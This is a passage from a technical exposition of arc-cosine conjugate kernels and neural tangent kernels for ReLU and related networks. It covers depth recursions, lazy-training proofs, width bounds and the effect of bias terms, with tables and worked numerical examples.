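At u = 0.03 the squared term is 0.00014, so the ReLU kernel is approximately a constant plus half the inner product. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which compares ReLU networks with gated ones, drops the squared term when approximating the ReLU network's kernel matrix.

### Input length and the factor of 2

Multiplying one input by a positive number s multiplies k_q by s^q. The kernel of an input with itself is 1 for degree 0, |x|² for degree 1 and 3|x|⁴ for degree 2. In general it is |x|^(2q) times the product of the odd numbers up to 2q − 1. The step kernel therefore discards the input's length, the ReLU kernel preserves it and higher-degree kernels magnify differences in it. Cho and Saul note that the Gaussian kernel exp(−λ|x − x'|²) also gives every input a feature vector of length 1, and that the plain inner product also preserves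 length. The ReLU kernel is still strongly nonlinear, since k_1(x, −x) is 0, while the inner product of x and −x is −|x|². Unlike the Gaussian kernel, the arc-cosine kernels have no width parameter.

Because of the scaling rule, every function in the space of k_1 has the form |x| g(x/|x|), so its values on the unit sphere determine it everywhere and it is zero at the origin. In *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes*, Dutordoir, Hensman and colleagues (2021) append a constant to each input, which gives the lifted input again, so the functions no longer have to be zero at the origin.

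Published formulas often differ by a factor of 2. Cho and Saul include the 2 in the definition, which matches a network scaled by sqrt(2/m). Papers that scale the network by sqrt(1/m), such as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* and *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025), get half of each kernel, with 1/(2π) in place of 1/π.

The halved version is the average product of two ReLU outputs. Subtracting the product of their means, |x| |x'| / (2π), gives their covariance. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that an AI model, Astra, used a formula for the covariances of ReLU units to rebuild parts of networks with fewer channels. It chose the new channels from the formula, without measuring how the network behaved. Astra used this method on 42 of the 50 test cases, and all 50 passed.

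### Other distributions of the hidden weights

The derivation of k_1 relies on the direction of (w_1, w_2) being uniform and independent of its length r. This is true for every distribution of w that is unchanged by rotations. Only the mean of r² differs, so the kernel is k_1 multiplied by the variance of a single weight. If w is uniform on the unit sphere, each weight has variance 1/d and the kernel is k_1/d. For step units the length of w has no effect, so the kernel is still 1 − θ/π.

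Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017), in *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, used a different method to prove the ReLU result for rotation-symmetric weight densities with finite variance. They showed that the kernel, as a function of θ, solves a differential equation that depends on the weight distribution only through a constant. Their examples include the multivariate t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution and whose entries are uncorrelated but not independent.

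Practitioners usually draw the weights independently, and the normal distribution is the only rotation-symmetric distribution with independent entries. Other distributions can give quite different kernels in low dimensions. Suppose d = 2 and each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For the perpendicular inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two activations are independent with mean 1/2, so the kernel is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. For the perpendicular inputs (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, one of the two inner products is always zero, so the kernel is 0. Normal weights give 0.318 for both pairs.

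In high dimensions the difference mostly disappears, because w·x is then a sum of many independent terms and the central limit theorem makes it nearly normal. Tsuchida and colleagues prove that the kernel converges to the arc-cosine kernel as d grows if the weights are independent with mean zero and a finite absolute third moment, and if the ratio of the input's largest coordinate to the input's length shrinks faster than d^(−1/4). An input whose coordinates all have the same size meets this condition, since its ratio is d^(−1/2). An input with a single nonzero coordinate has a ratio of 1 and fails the condition in any dimension, and the ±1 weights above still give 0.5 for two such inputs on different axes.

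To test whether real data meet the condition, Tsuchida and colleagues resized face photographs and speech recordings to a range of dimensions and measured the ratio. They concluded that the condition is reasonable to assume for images and audio. They also sampled random networks with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, drawing the weights from a family of distributions that approaches the uniform distribution, and the measured kernels followed the arc-cosine curve. For dense, high-dimensional inputs, the choice between normal and uniform initial weights therefore makes little difference to the conjugate kernel.

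### Leaky ReLU and smooth activations

The leaky ReLU returns z for positive z and az for negative z, where a is a small constant such as 0.2. It equals ReLU(z) − a ReLU(−z), so the product of two leaky activations has four terms, each of which is a product of ReLUs. Changing the sign of both arguments does not change the average, and changing the sign of one replaces θ with π − θ. With the factor 2, the kernel is

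|x| |x'| [ (1 + a²) κ_1(u) − 2a κ_1(−u) ]

The formula for κ_1 implies that κ_1(u) − κ_1(−u) = u, which simplifies this to

|x| |x'| [ (1 − a)² κ_1(u) + 2a u ]

This is a weighted sum of the ReLU kernel and the ordinary inner product. Setting a = 0 gives the ReLU, a = 1 gives a linear unit, and a = −1 gives the absolute value. Dividing the kernel by 1 + a² makes it 1 at angle zero. With a = 0.2, the normalized kernel is 0.20 for perpendicular inputs and −0.38 for opposite ones. It can be negative because a leaky unit can output negative numbers.

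This method needs an activation made of straight pieces or powers that meet at zero. Cho and Saul's 2011 paper shows what happens when the step moves away from zero. If every unit switches on at the same nonzero threshold, the kernel has no closed form, only one-dimensional integrals that a program can store in a lookup table. If the step is smoothed instead, by replacing it with the cumulative normal distribution of variance σ², the formula survives with a small change:

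1 − (1/π) arccos( x·x' / sqrt( (|x|² + σ²)(|x'|² + σ²) ) )

A smoothed step is the average of a step over a random threshold. This average is taken independently at each input, so the smoothing adds σ² to each variance but nothing to the covariance. A random bias is the same at both inputs, so it adds to both variances and to the covariance.

Smooth activations generally lead to formulas in which length and angle do not separate. The GELU, common in language models, is z times the cumulative normal distribution at z. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, derived its kernel, which combines rational functions of the lengths with an arctangent. For two perpendicular inputs of length s, and with the factor 2, it reduces to

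s⁴ / (π(1 + s²))

The ReLU kernel for the same inputs is s²/π. At s = 1 the GELU kernel is half as large, but the ratio of the two approaches 1 as s grows, because the GELU is close to the ReLU when its argument is large in magnitude. Doubling both input lengths from s = 1 to s = 2 multiplies the GELU kernel by 6.4 and the ReLU kernel by 4.

Han and colleagues collect closed forms for more than a dozen activations. A suitably shifted sine wave, for example, has the Gaussian kernel exp(−A|x − x'|²) as its conjugate kernel. Where no formula exists, they approximate the two-dimensional average numerically at a fixed set of points. As the number of points grows, the error falls exponentially for smooth activations but only as a power of that number for the ReLU, because of its kink at zero. Holzmüller and Schölpple (*Beyond ReLU*, 2026) show that this kink also affects the function space. By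 their measure, the leaky ReLU is exactly as smooth as the ReLU, while the GELU and tanh are infinitely smooth.

### Deeper networks

The formula for k_q needs only the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. The kernel of one layer supplies both for the features that enter the next layer, so the formula can be applied again. Let k^(h) be the kernel after h hidden layers. Cho and Saul's recursion is

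k^(h+1)(x, x') = [ k^(h)(x, x) k^(h)(x', x') ]^(q/2) κ_q(u_h)

u_h = k^(h)(x, x') / sqrt( k^(h)(x, x) k^(h)(x', x') )

For ReLU layers and inputs of length 1, this means applying κ_1 once per layer. Perpendicular inputs have kernel values 0.318, 0.494, 0.605 and 0.681 after one, two, three and four layers, and the angle between their features shrinks from 90 degrees to 71, 60, 53 and 47.

The angle keeps shrinking towards zero because each layer raises the cosine towards 1. The increase, κ_1(u) − u = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, is positive at every angle above zero. At small angles each layer subtracts only about θ²/(3π) from the angle, so after h layers the angle is roughly 3π/h radians, or about 5 degrees after 100 layers. Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher prove that the angle also converges to zero for leaky ReLU networks. They observed the shrinking in random networks with up to 128 hidden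 layers, and argue that it makes very deep networks hard to train, because the output comes to depend only on the length of the input.

The GELU need not behave this way. In *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, Tsuchida and colleagues fitted Gaussian processes to noisy values of a sine function on a circle, with kernels of depth 1 to 64. The deep ReLU kernels underfitted and the deep GELU kernels overfitted. They consider neither behaviour good or bad in itself, since the right amount of smoothing depends on the data. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) shows that on the sphere, deep ReLU kernels have essentially the same function space as the shallow one, so depth changes the norm by at most a constant factor.

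### Cho and Saul's experiments

Cho and Saul tested the kernels in support vector machines, which are kernel classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. They used two sets of 28 × 28 pixel images that earlier researchers had designed to compare deep networks with kernel methods. The task in rectangles-image is to tell whether a rectangle is wider than it is tall, and the task in convex is to tell whether a white region is convex. The training sets had 12,000 and 8,000 images, respectively, and each test set had 50,000. They took the results for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and for a deep belief net, a multilayer network that first learns from the images without labels, from the earlier benchmarks.

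| Test error (%) | Arc-cosine kernels | Gaussian kernel | Deep belief net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles-image | 22.36 to 25.64 | 24.04 | 22.50 |
| Convex | 17.15 to 20.51 | 19.13 | 18.63 |

The ranges cover 18 kernels, with degree 0, 1 or 2 in the first layer and one to six layers. The low end of each range is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 18 results on the test set. On rectangles-image, the best kernel beats the deep belief net by only 0.14 percentage points, less than the sampling error of about 0.19 for a test set of this size. Its lead of 1.48 points on convex is too large to be sampling error. Kernels with several layers often did better than those with one.

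The layers above the first always had degree 1, because other degrees performed badly there. Cho and Saul suggest that they did so because only degree 1 preserves the length of its input. Three layers of degree 2, for example, increase an input's squared length from 4 to 48, then 6,912, then about 143 million.

On problems with ten classes, plain support vector machines with arc-cosine kernels compared poorly with deep networks. Cho and Saul got better results from a "multilayer kernel machine", which repeatedly extracts principal components from the kernel's features and keeps the most informative ones. Its error on handwritten digits over random-pixel backgrounds ranged from 6.36 to 7.52%, against 6.73% for the deep belief net. On digits over photographic backgrounds, its error ranged from 18.43 to 29.79%, against 16.31% for the deep belief net.

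In 2011 Cho and Saul compared single-layer kernels based on step units with the Gaussian kernel on eight data sets, and the Gaussian kernel had the lowest error on five. When they added five layers of degree 1, the Gaussian kernel had the lowest error on four. Tuning the threshold gave the largest gain. On a simpler version of the rectangles task, a tuned nonzero threshold reduced the step kernel's error from 13.08% to 2.48%, compared with 2.11% for the Gaussian kernel.

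## How gradient descent on a wide network becomes kernel regression

When gradient descent trains all the weights of a very wide network, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) replaces the conjugate kernel. The NTK's formula follows from the chain rule, and the kernel barely changes during training because of how the network is scaled.

### From the chain rule to a kernel

Collect all the parameters in one list θ, and let f_t be the network's function at training time t. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, changes the parameters at the rate

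dθ/dt = the sum over i of (y_i − f_t(x_i)) ∇f_t(x_i)

where ∇f_t(x) is the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every parameter. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ/dt, whether or not x is a training input. Substituting the first equation gives

df_t(x)/dt = the sum over i of Θ_t(x, x_i) (y_i − f_t(x_i)), where Θ_t(x, x') = ∇f_t(x)·∇f_t(x')

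The function Θ_t is the NTK at time t. This equation is exact and holds for any differentiable model of any size. An error at the training input x_i changes the output at x in proportion to Θ_t(x, x_i).

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler's *Neural Tangent Kernel* interprets this equation as gradient descent on the function itself. The loss is convex in the network's outputs, with a single minimum, but it is not convex in the parameters, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Θ_t(X, X) stays above some positive number, the training error must shrink to zero. But Θ_t depends on the parameters, so it is random at the start and changes during training.

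### The kernel of the bias-free ReLU network

For the network f(x) = sqrt(2/m) × the sum over j of a_j ReLU(w_j·x), the derivatives are

with respect to a_j: sqrt(2/m) ReLU(w_j·x)

with respect to w_j: sqrt(2/m) a_j step(w_j·x) x

Multiplying the derivatives at x by those at x' and adding over all the parameters gives the kernel at initialization:

Θ_0(x, x') = (2/m) × the sum over j of ReLU(w_j·x) ReLU(w_j·x') + (x·x') (2/m) × the sum over j of a_j² step(w_j·x) step(w_j·x')

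By the law of large numbers, the first part converges to the arc-cosine kernel k_1, which is the conjugate kernel. In the second part, a_j² has mean 1 and is independent of w_j, so the sum converges to k_0. The limit is

Θ(x, x') = k_1(x, x') + (x·x') k_0(x, x')

For inputs of length 1 at angle θ, this equals (1/π)(sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ). The table shows the two parts.

| Angle | Output weights (conjugate kernel) | Hidden weights | NTK |
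|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.333 | 0.942 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 120° | 0.109 | −0.167 | −0.058 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the conjugate kernel, the NTK is negative at angles between about 113 and 180 degrees, so raising the output at one input slightly lowers it at an input 120 degrees away. The factor k_0 in the hidden-weight part also gives the NTK a sharp peak near angle zero, and the conjugate kernel has no such peak.

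Only the parameters that training changes contribute to the kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, note that the older kernels of neural networks come only from derivatives with respect to the output layer's parameters. Trained biases add their own term, which is the whole kernel if training changes only the biases, as in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026).

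Networks with more layers follow a recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived. If Θ^(h) is the NTK with h hidden layers and k^(h) the conjugate kernel, then for unit inputs

Θ^(h+1) = k^(h+1) + κ_0(u_h) Θ^(h)

where u_h is the cosine between the features after h layers. The first term comes from the new output weights and the second from all the earlier ones. At 60 degrees, a second hidden layer gives 0.684 + 0.708 × 0.942 = 1.351. On the diagonal each layer of weights contributes 1, so the value is 3.

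### Why the kernel stays nearly constant

The simplest case has one training example, a unit input x_1 with target 1, and a network whose output there starts at 0. The kernel at (x_1, x_1) is 2, so the error shrinks as e^(−2t), and its total over time is 1/2. Multiplying the derivatives by this total gives the changes in a hidden unit that is on at x_1:

change in a_j = ReLU(w_j·x_1) / sqrt(2m)

change in w_j = a_j x_1 / sqrt(2m)

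Units that are off at x_1 do not change. At width 1,000 the factor 1/sqrt(2m) is 0.022, so weights that start at a typical size of 1 move by about 2%.

The output still rises from 0 to 1. To first order, the change in unit j adds [ReLU(w_j·x_1)² + a_j²]/m to the output if the unit is on. Each contribution is only of order 1/m, but none is negative, so they add up instead of cancelling. The two terms each average 1/2 over all the units, so the total is 1. At initialization, the units' contributions are larger, of order 1/sqrt(m), but have random signs.

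The ReLU needs one more check because its derivative jumps when a unit switches on or off. In this example, a unit switches off at x_1 only if a_j is negative and w_j·x_1 starts within |a_j|/sqrt(2m) of zero. About 0.36% of units switch off at width 1,000, and about 0.036% at width 100,000. The number of these units grows from about 4 to about 36, but the kernel averages over all units, so only the fraction matters.

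The same reasoning extends to n examples. When the kernel is constant, the squared distance that the whole parameter list moves is

(y − f_0(X))·Θ^-1 (y − f_0(X))

which is the squared norm, in the NTK's function space, of the correction that training adds to f_0. It does not depend on the width. A wider network spreads the same distance over more parameters, so each one moves less.

The distance the weights move depends on the targets. Suppose the starting outputs are zero and two unit-length inputs are 1 degree apart. The squared distance is 0.5 if both targets are 1, but 341 if the targets are 1 and −1. In the second case, at width 1,000, the weights of a typical hidden unit would have to move by about 0.58. This is comparable to the spread of w_j·x, so the kernel could not stay fixed.

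If the parameters move only a short distance, a first-order expansion describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)·(θ − θ_0)

This model is linear in the parameters but not in x. For a smooth activation, its error is at most of order (distance moved)²/sqrt(m). Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, points out that this bound depends on using the total distance moved by all the parameters. If the proof only assumes that no single parameter moves more than a fixed amount, the possible curvature grows like sqrt(m) and the expansion no longer gives a useful bound.

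St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object that "lazy" is a misleading name for this regime, because a layer can change substantially in aggregate even if no unit changes much. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured the last hidden layer. It moved a distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, while the largest change in any single unit was 0.10 and 0.14. The experiment supports the claim about aggregate movement but not the claim about single units, since their largest change did not shrink between these widths. In the one-example case above, the inputs to the ReLUs also move a distance of 1/2 at any width. But the kernel depends on inner products of the layer divided by the width m. The layer's length grows like sqrt(m), so a bounded movement changes these inner products by only about 1/sqrt(m).

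### The proofs

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the NTK converges to a fixed kernel at initialization and stays there during training. Their result on training takes the layers to infinite width one after another and requires a twice-differentiable activation with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. They remark that this smoothness does not seem strictly necessary, and used ReLU networks in their experiments. With three hidden layers of width 500, the kernel grew visibly over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. On four training points, networks of width 50 already had roughly the mean and variance that the limit predicts.

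Lee, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2019 that wide networks of any depth follow their linearised versions during training. They also found that the two agree closely at practical widths, across several architectures, optimisers and loss functions.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof for ReLU networks with an explicit finite width. It showed that, for a unit-length test input, a fully trained ReLU network's prediction is within ε of the NTK's kernel regression prediction, with high probability, if the network's width exceeds a polynomial in n, the depth, 1/ε and the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. The proof allows all the layers to be wide at once.

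Arora and colleagues also gave an exact algorithm for the NTK of convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. Earlier researchers had estimated such kernels from the gradients of finite random networks. Kernel regression with the exact kernel of an 11-layer network classified 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, 10 percentage points above the best previous result for a fixed kernel and 5 or 6 points below matching trained finite networks. Using the exact kernel matters in practice, because on a two-class version of the task, linearising a finite network could lower accuracy by 5 points. This qualifies the close agreement that Lee and colleagues reported.

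### The prediction over time

With Θ constant, the training outputs follow a linear differential equation whose solution is

f_t(X) = y + e^(−Θt) (f_0(X) − y)

Here e^(−Θt) is a matrix exponential, which multiplies each eigenvector of Θ(X, X) by e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Substituting this into the equation for a general input and integrating gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ^-1 (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f_0(X))

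Each component of the error therefore decays at its own rate. Two unit inputs 60 degrees apart have a kernel matrix with 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it, so the eigenvalues are 2.942 and 1.058. The average of the two errors decays at the rate set by the larger eigenvalue and falls to 1% of its starting value by t = 1.6, while their difference decays at the rate set by the smaller one and takes until t = 4.4 to fall that far.

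If the inputs are only 1 degree apart, the NTK's smaller eigenvalue is 0.0059, and the network takes until t = 790 to fit the difference. Training only the output layer takes until about t = 30,000, because the conjugate kernel's smaller eigenvalue is 0.00015. Training the hidden weights as well separates nearby inputs this much faster because they give the NTK its sharp peak.

Jacot and colleagues suggested that these different rates explain why stopping training early can help. Gradient descent fits the components with large eigenvalues first, and the rest are often mostly noise. On the sphere, the eigenvalues correspond to frequencies, so a network learns some frequencies sooner than others.

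As t grows, the exponential vanishes and the prediction becomes

f(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ^-1 (y − f_0(X))

This is kernel regression without a ridge on the targets minus the network's initial outputs, with the initial function added back. Computing it directly requires inverting the full n-by-n kernel matrix. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, considered this feasible for up to roughly 10,000 examples without major optimisations.

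### The leftover starting function

The final prediction still contains f_0(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ^-1 f_0(X). This term is zero at the training inputs but random elsewhere, and it does not shrink as the width grows. It can be larger than the part of the prediction learned from the labels. In the earlier example with one training input and a perpendicular test input, the average prediction was 0.16 and its standard deviation over random initializations was 0.96.

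The simplest remedy is to train f − f_0 instead of f. The starting function is then zero, and the network converges to Θ(x, X) Θ^-1 y, the smallest-norm function that fits the data. Another is to draw half of the hidden units at random and copy each one with the opposite output weight, so that every pair cancels and the network starts at zero. The kernel has the same limit, although it now averages over m/2 independent units instead of m.

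Arora and colleagues instead multiply the network's output by a small constant c. This makes f_0 small and multiplies the kernel by c². The factor c² slows training but cancels in the final prediction. The weights must move about 1/c times as far to reach the same targets, so the width their result requires grows with 1/c. The output scale also determines whether a network leaves the kernel regime.

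Petersen and Zech show that, in a model that is exactly linear in its features, gradient descent with a ridge penalty reaches the same solution from any starting point. This result is harder to extend to a network, because penalising large weights also changes the kernel.

### Scaling, step size and weight decay

The factor sqrt(2/m) in front of the sum is essential. Moving it into the initial variance of the output weights would leave the distribution of the starting function unchanged but alter the gradients. As Golikov and colleagues explain, the output weights would then start at size 1/sqrt(m) and receive changes of order 1, so they would not stay near their starting values, and the kernel would grow in proportion to m.

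Dividing the learning rate by m stops the growth but gives a different limit. Petersen and Zech show that in a shallow network with a single learning rate, the small output weights shrink the gradients of the hidden weights, so the limit is the conjugate kernel alone. They call it the neural tangent kernel, so the name can refer to different functions in different texts. To recover k_1 + (x·x') k_0 under this scaling, the hidden weights need a learning rate of order m times that of the output weights.

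The step size must also be small enough. Each gradient descent step of size η multiplies the error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the component grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue therefore sets the limit, and for ReLU networks it grows with n. With 1,000 nearly perpendicular unit inputs, every off-diagonal entry is about 0.318, the largest eigenvalue is about 320, and the step size must stay below about 0.006. Above the limit the linear model diverges at once, but a smaller step fixes this. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists stochastic gradient descent and infinite training time among the conditions of the theory. Neither is essential, since the derivation uses the full gradient and the solution holds at every t.

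Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, changes the kernel however wide the network is. With decay rate μ, every weight shrinks like e^(−μt), apart from small changes caused by the data. The NTK of the shallow network is quadratic in the weights, so it shrinks like e^(−2μt) and is no longer constant once t is comparable to 1/μ. Penalising the distance from the starting weights avoids this problem and gives kernel ridge regression, with f_0 still added.

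Jacot and colleagues' theorem requires the size of the error signal, summed over training, to stay bounded. It does under squared loss, because the errors decay exponentially. Under logistic loss, which is common in classification, the signal decays only like 1/t when the data are separable, so its total grows without limit. The theorem then covers any fixed training time but not training to convergence.

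### How wide is wide enough

At finite width, the approximation can be inaccurate because the kernel starts far from its limit or drifts during training. For the shallow network at initialization, Θ_0(x, x) at a unit input has mean 2 and variance 12/m, so at width 1,000 it is typically within about 0.11 of 2.

The drift is harder to bound, and early proofs required enormous widths. In 2019 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent fits the training data for shallow ReLU networks, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue λ_0 of a kernel matrix. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) gives the width requirement from this early work as n⁶/λ_0⁴. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10^18. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi later required only that the square root of the number of parameters exceed n. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions,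 this means a width of about 10,000, ignoring constants. For the logistic loss, Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky needed a width that grows only with powers of log n.

Zhu wrote the convergence argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers shallow tanh networks with frozen bias terms and paired units that start at zero, but not ReLU networks. For 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, it requires a width of about 2 × 10^8 to control the kernel at the start and between about 2.5 × 10^15 and 5.4 × 10^15 to control its drift. With 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, the drift condition rises to between 1 × 10^16 and 5.5 × 10^16. A sharper estimate of the kernel's variance could make the first condition dozens of times weaker, but the drift condition would remain.

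These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and networks in Jacot and colleagues' experiments behaved much like the limit at widths in the hundreds or thousands. The proofs require larger widths partly because they assume the worst case, in which the errors lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In the example with two inputs 1 degree apart, this happens for targets of 1 and −1 but not for targets of 1 and 1. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives a convergence bound for widths of order 1/λ_0², but notes that such bounds are nearly flat in practice, while real training is fast.

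A network can fit the training data and still disagree with kernel regression at new inputs. Two 2026 papers bound this gap for deep networks of width m trained for T steps of size η. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) shows that the average squared gap between the network and kernel gradient descent is at most of order d(ηT)⁴/m, times a factor that grows exponentially with depth. For ReLU networks, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* proves a bound of order L^(14/3)(ηT)^(7/3)/m^(1/3), where L is the depth. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 therefore takes a network 100 times as wide in the first case and a million times as wide in the second.

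Much of this difference may come from the proofs. The averaging argument used for a smooth activation also shows that, at a single pair of inputs, the ReLU kernel at initialization approaches its limit at the rate 1/sqrt(m). The harder steps are to bound the error over all pairs of inputs at once and to count the units that switch on or off during training.

Both bounds grow with the training time, so they are useful only if training stops early. Zhou and colleagues choose the stopping time that gives the best possible error rate for kernel methods. If the target lies in the NTK's function space and nothing more is known about the eigenvalues, the required width is of order n^2.5 for gradient descent and n^3 for stochastic gradient descent, ignoring factors of dimension and depth. Zhou and colleagues train the hidden weights and keep the output weights fixed.

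### Width and depth together

All of the limits above keep the depth fixed while the width grows. Arora and colleagues show that a width of order L^14/ε⁴ is enough to keep the kernel at initialization within an error ε of its limit, where L is now the number of hidden layers. A smaller width may also be enough, but deeper networks do need more width, because each layer adds its own random error and passes on the errors of earlier layers.

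According to earlier work summarised in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026), the ratio of depth to width largely determines how far the kernel of a fully connected network is from its limit. In residual networks, by contrast, where shortcuts carry each layer's input past it, the order in which depth and width go to infinity makes no difference if the layers are suitably scaled. In linear recurrent networks the errors build up faster, and depth already matters when it is comparable to the square root of the width.

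Matveev and colleagues tested convolutional networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels (the counterpart of width) on a two-class image task. They measured how much the kernel varied between 1,000 random starts and how much it rotated during training, meaning how far its matrix changed apart from an overall scaling factor. When the initial weights had a large variance, or the critical variance at which signals neither die out nor become chaotic with depth, both quantities rose with the ratio of depth to channels. At small variances, the kernel hardly varied between starts but still rotated more in deeper networks. With 256 channels, the rotation grew tenfold with depth while the variation between starts stayed nearly the same.

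A kernel that is predictable at the start can therefore still drift, which agrees with Zhu's finding that drift sets the stricter condition. The evidence is limited to one task, tanh activations and three training runs per configuration. The ratio also does not explain why convolutional networks differed from fully connected ones. The kernel changed substantially in size, though not in direction, even in wide, shallow convolutional networks, while fully connected networks at critical and larger variances approached a constant kernel.

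If the width is infinite and the depth then grows, the kernel's predictions at new inputs stop depending on the training data. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that ReLU networks avoid this if the depth and the training time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) instead uses a network with shortcut connections whose kernel converges as the depth, rather than the width, grows.

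## What bias terms change in the kernels

The NTK formula k_1 + (x·x') k_0 holds for a network without bias terms. Adding biases to the hidden units changes the kernels, and the change depends on the biases' scale beta and on whether they start at zero or at random values.

### The lifted input

When the biases start as standard normal variables, the network is a bias-free network on the lifted input z = (x, beta), so the arc-cosine formulas apply with z in place of x. The quantities they need are

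|z|² = |x|² + beta²

z·z' = x·x' + beta²

cos ψ = (x·x' + beta²) / sqrt( (|x|² + beta²)(|x'|² + beta²) )

where ψ is the angle between the lifted inputs. Lifting leaves the distance between two inputs unchanged, because both get the same extra coordinate, but it changes the angle. Two opposite inputs of length 1 are 180 degrees apart, and with beta = 1 their lifted versions are 90 degrees apart. Bach (2023), in *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks*, points out that ψ never exceeds 90 degrees if no input is longer than beta.

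Theorists often prove a result for networks without biases and then extend it by lifting the data. The extension is valid only if the lifted data still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025), for example, assumes that inputs with different labels do not have positive inner products. Lifting with beta = 1 adds 1 to every inner product, so two inputs with different labels and an inner product of −0.5 end up with 0.5, which violates the assumption. The paper notes that the assumption still holds after lifting when all the inputs have norms much larger than 1.

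### Three treatments of the biases

The kernels depend on how the biases are initialized and whether training changes them. Holzmüller and Schölpple distinguish networks with no biases, with zero-initialized biases, and with randomly initialized biases.

With no biases, the kernels are the ones already derived:

conjugate kernel: k_1(x, x')

NTK: k_1(x, x') + (x·x') k_0(x, x')

If the biases start at zero and training changes them, the initial network is the same random function as before, so the conjugate kernel does not change. The NTK gains a term from the derivatives with respect to b_j, which are sqrt(2/m) a_j beta step(w_j·x). Multiplying these derivatives at x and x', adding over the units and letting the width grow gives beta² k_0(x, x'). The kernels are therefore

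conjugate kernel: k_1(x, x')

NTK: k_1(x, x') + (x·x' + beta²) k_0(x, x')

Here beta affects only the learning rate of the biases. Setting beta to 1 and multiplying the biases' learning rate by the original beta² gives the same NTK.

If the biases start as standard normal variables, the lifted inputs replace the original ones in both kernels:

conjugate kernel: k_1(z, z')

NTK: k_1(z, z') + (x·x' + beta²) k_0(z, z')

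The table gives the values for inputs of length 1 and beta = 1.

| | No biases | Biases start at zero | Biases start at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate kernel, 0° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conjugate kernel, 60° | 0.609 | 0.609 | 1.576 |
| Conjugate kernel, 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.637 |
| NTK, 0° | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| NTK, 60° | 0.942 | 1.609 | 2.731 |
| NTK, 180° | 0 | 0 | 0.637 |

With random biases, two unit inputs 60 degrees apart have a lifted inner product of 1.5 and lifted lengths of sqrt(2). The cosine between the lifted inputs is therefore 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of 41.4 degrees. The conjugate kernel is 2 κ_1(0.75) = 1.576, and adding 1.5 κ_0(0.75) = 1.155 gives an NTK of 2.731.

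The effect of random initial biases is clearest for opposite inputs, x and −x. Without random biases, no unit is on at both inputs, so the two outputs are uncorrelated at initialization and training on one input does not change the output at the other. With random biases, a quarter of the units are on at both inputs, and the conjugate kernel becomes 2/π ≈ 0.637. The NTK has the same value because the hidden weights' contribution of −0.5 cancels the biases' contribution of +0.5.

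A small bias scale makes little difference for inputs of this kind. With randomly initialized biases and beta = 0.1, the value Jacot and colleagues used, the NTK at 60 degrees is 0.959, compared with 0.942 without biases.

### Inputs of different lengths

The table covers only inputs of length 1. The three treatments differ much more when the lengths vary, as they do in most data.

The output of a bias-free network scales with the length of its input, so a classifier that uses the output's sign gives an image the same label at any brightness. With biases, the label can depend on the input's length as well as its direction, and the output at the origin need not be zero.

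How much freedom it gains depends on the starting values. With biases that start at zero, k_1(x, x') and (x·x') k_0(x, x') grow in proportion to the length of x, while beta² k_0(x, x') does not depend on the length at all. Every function that training can add in the wide limit therefore has the form

|x| g(direction of x) + h(direction of x)

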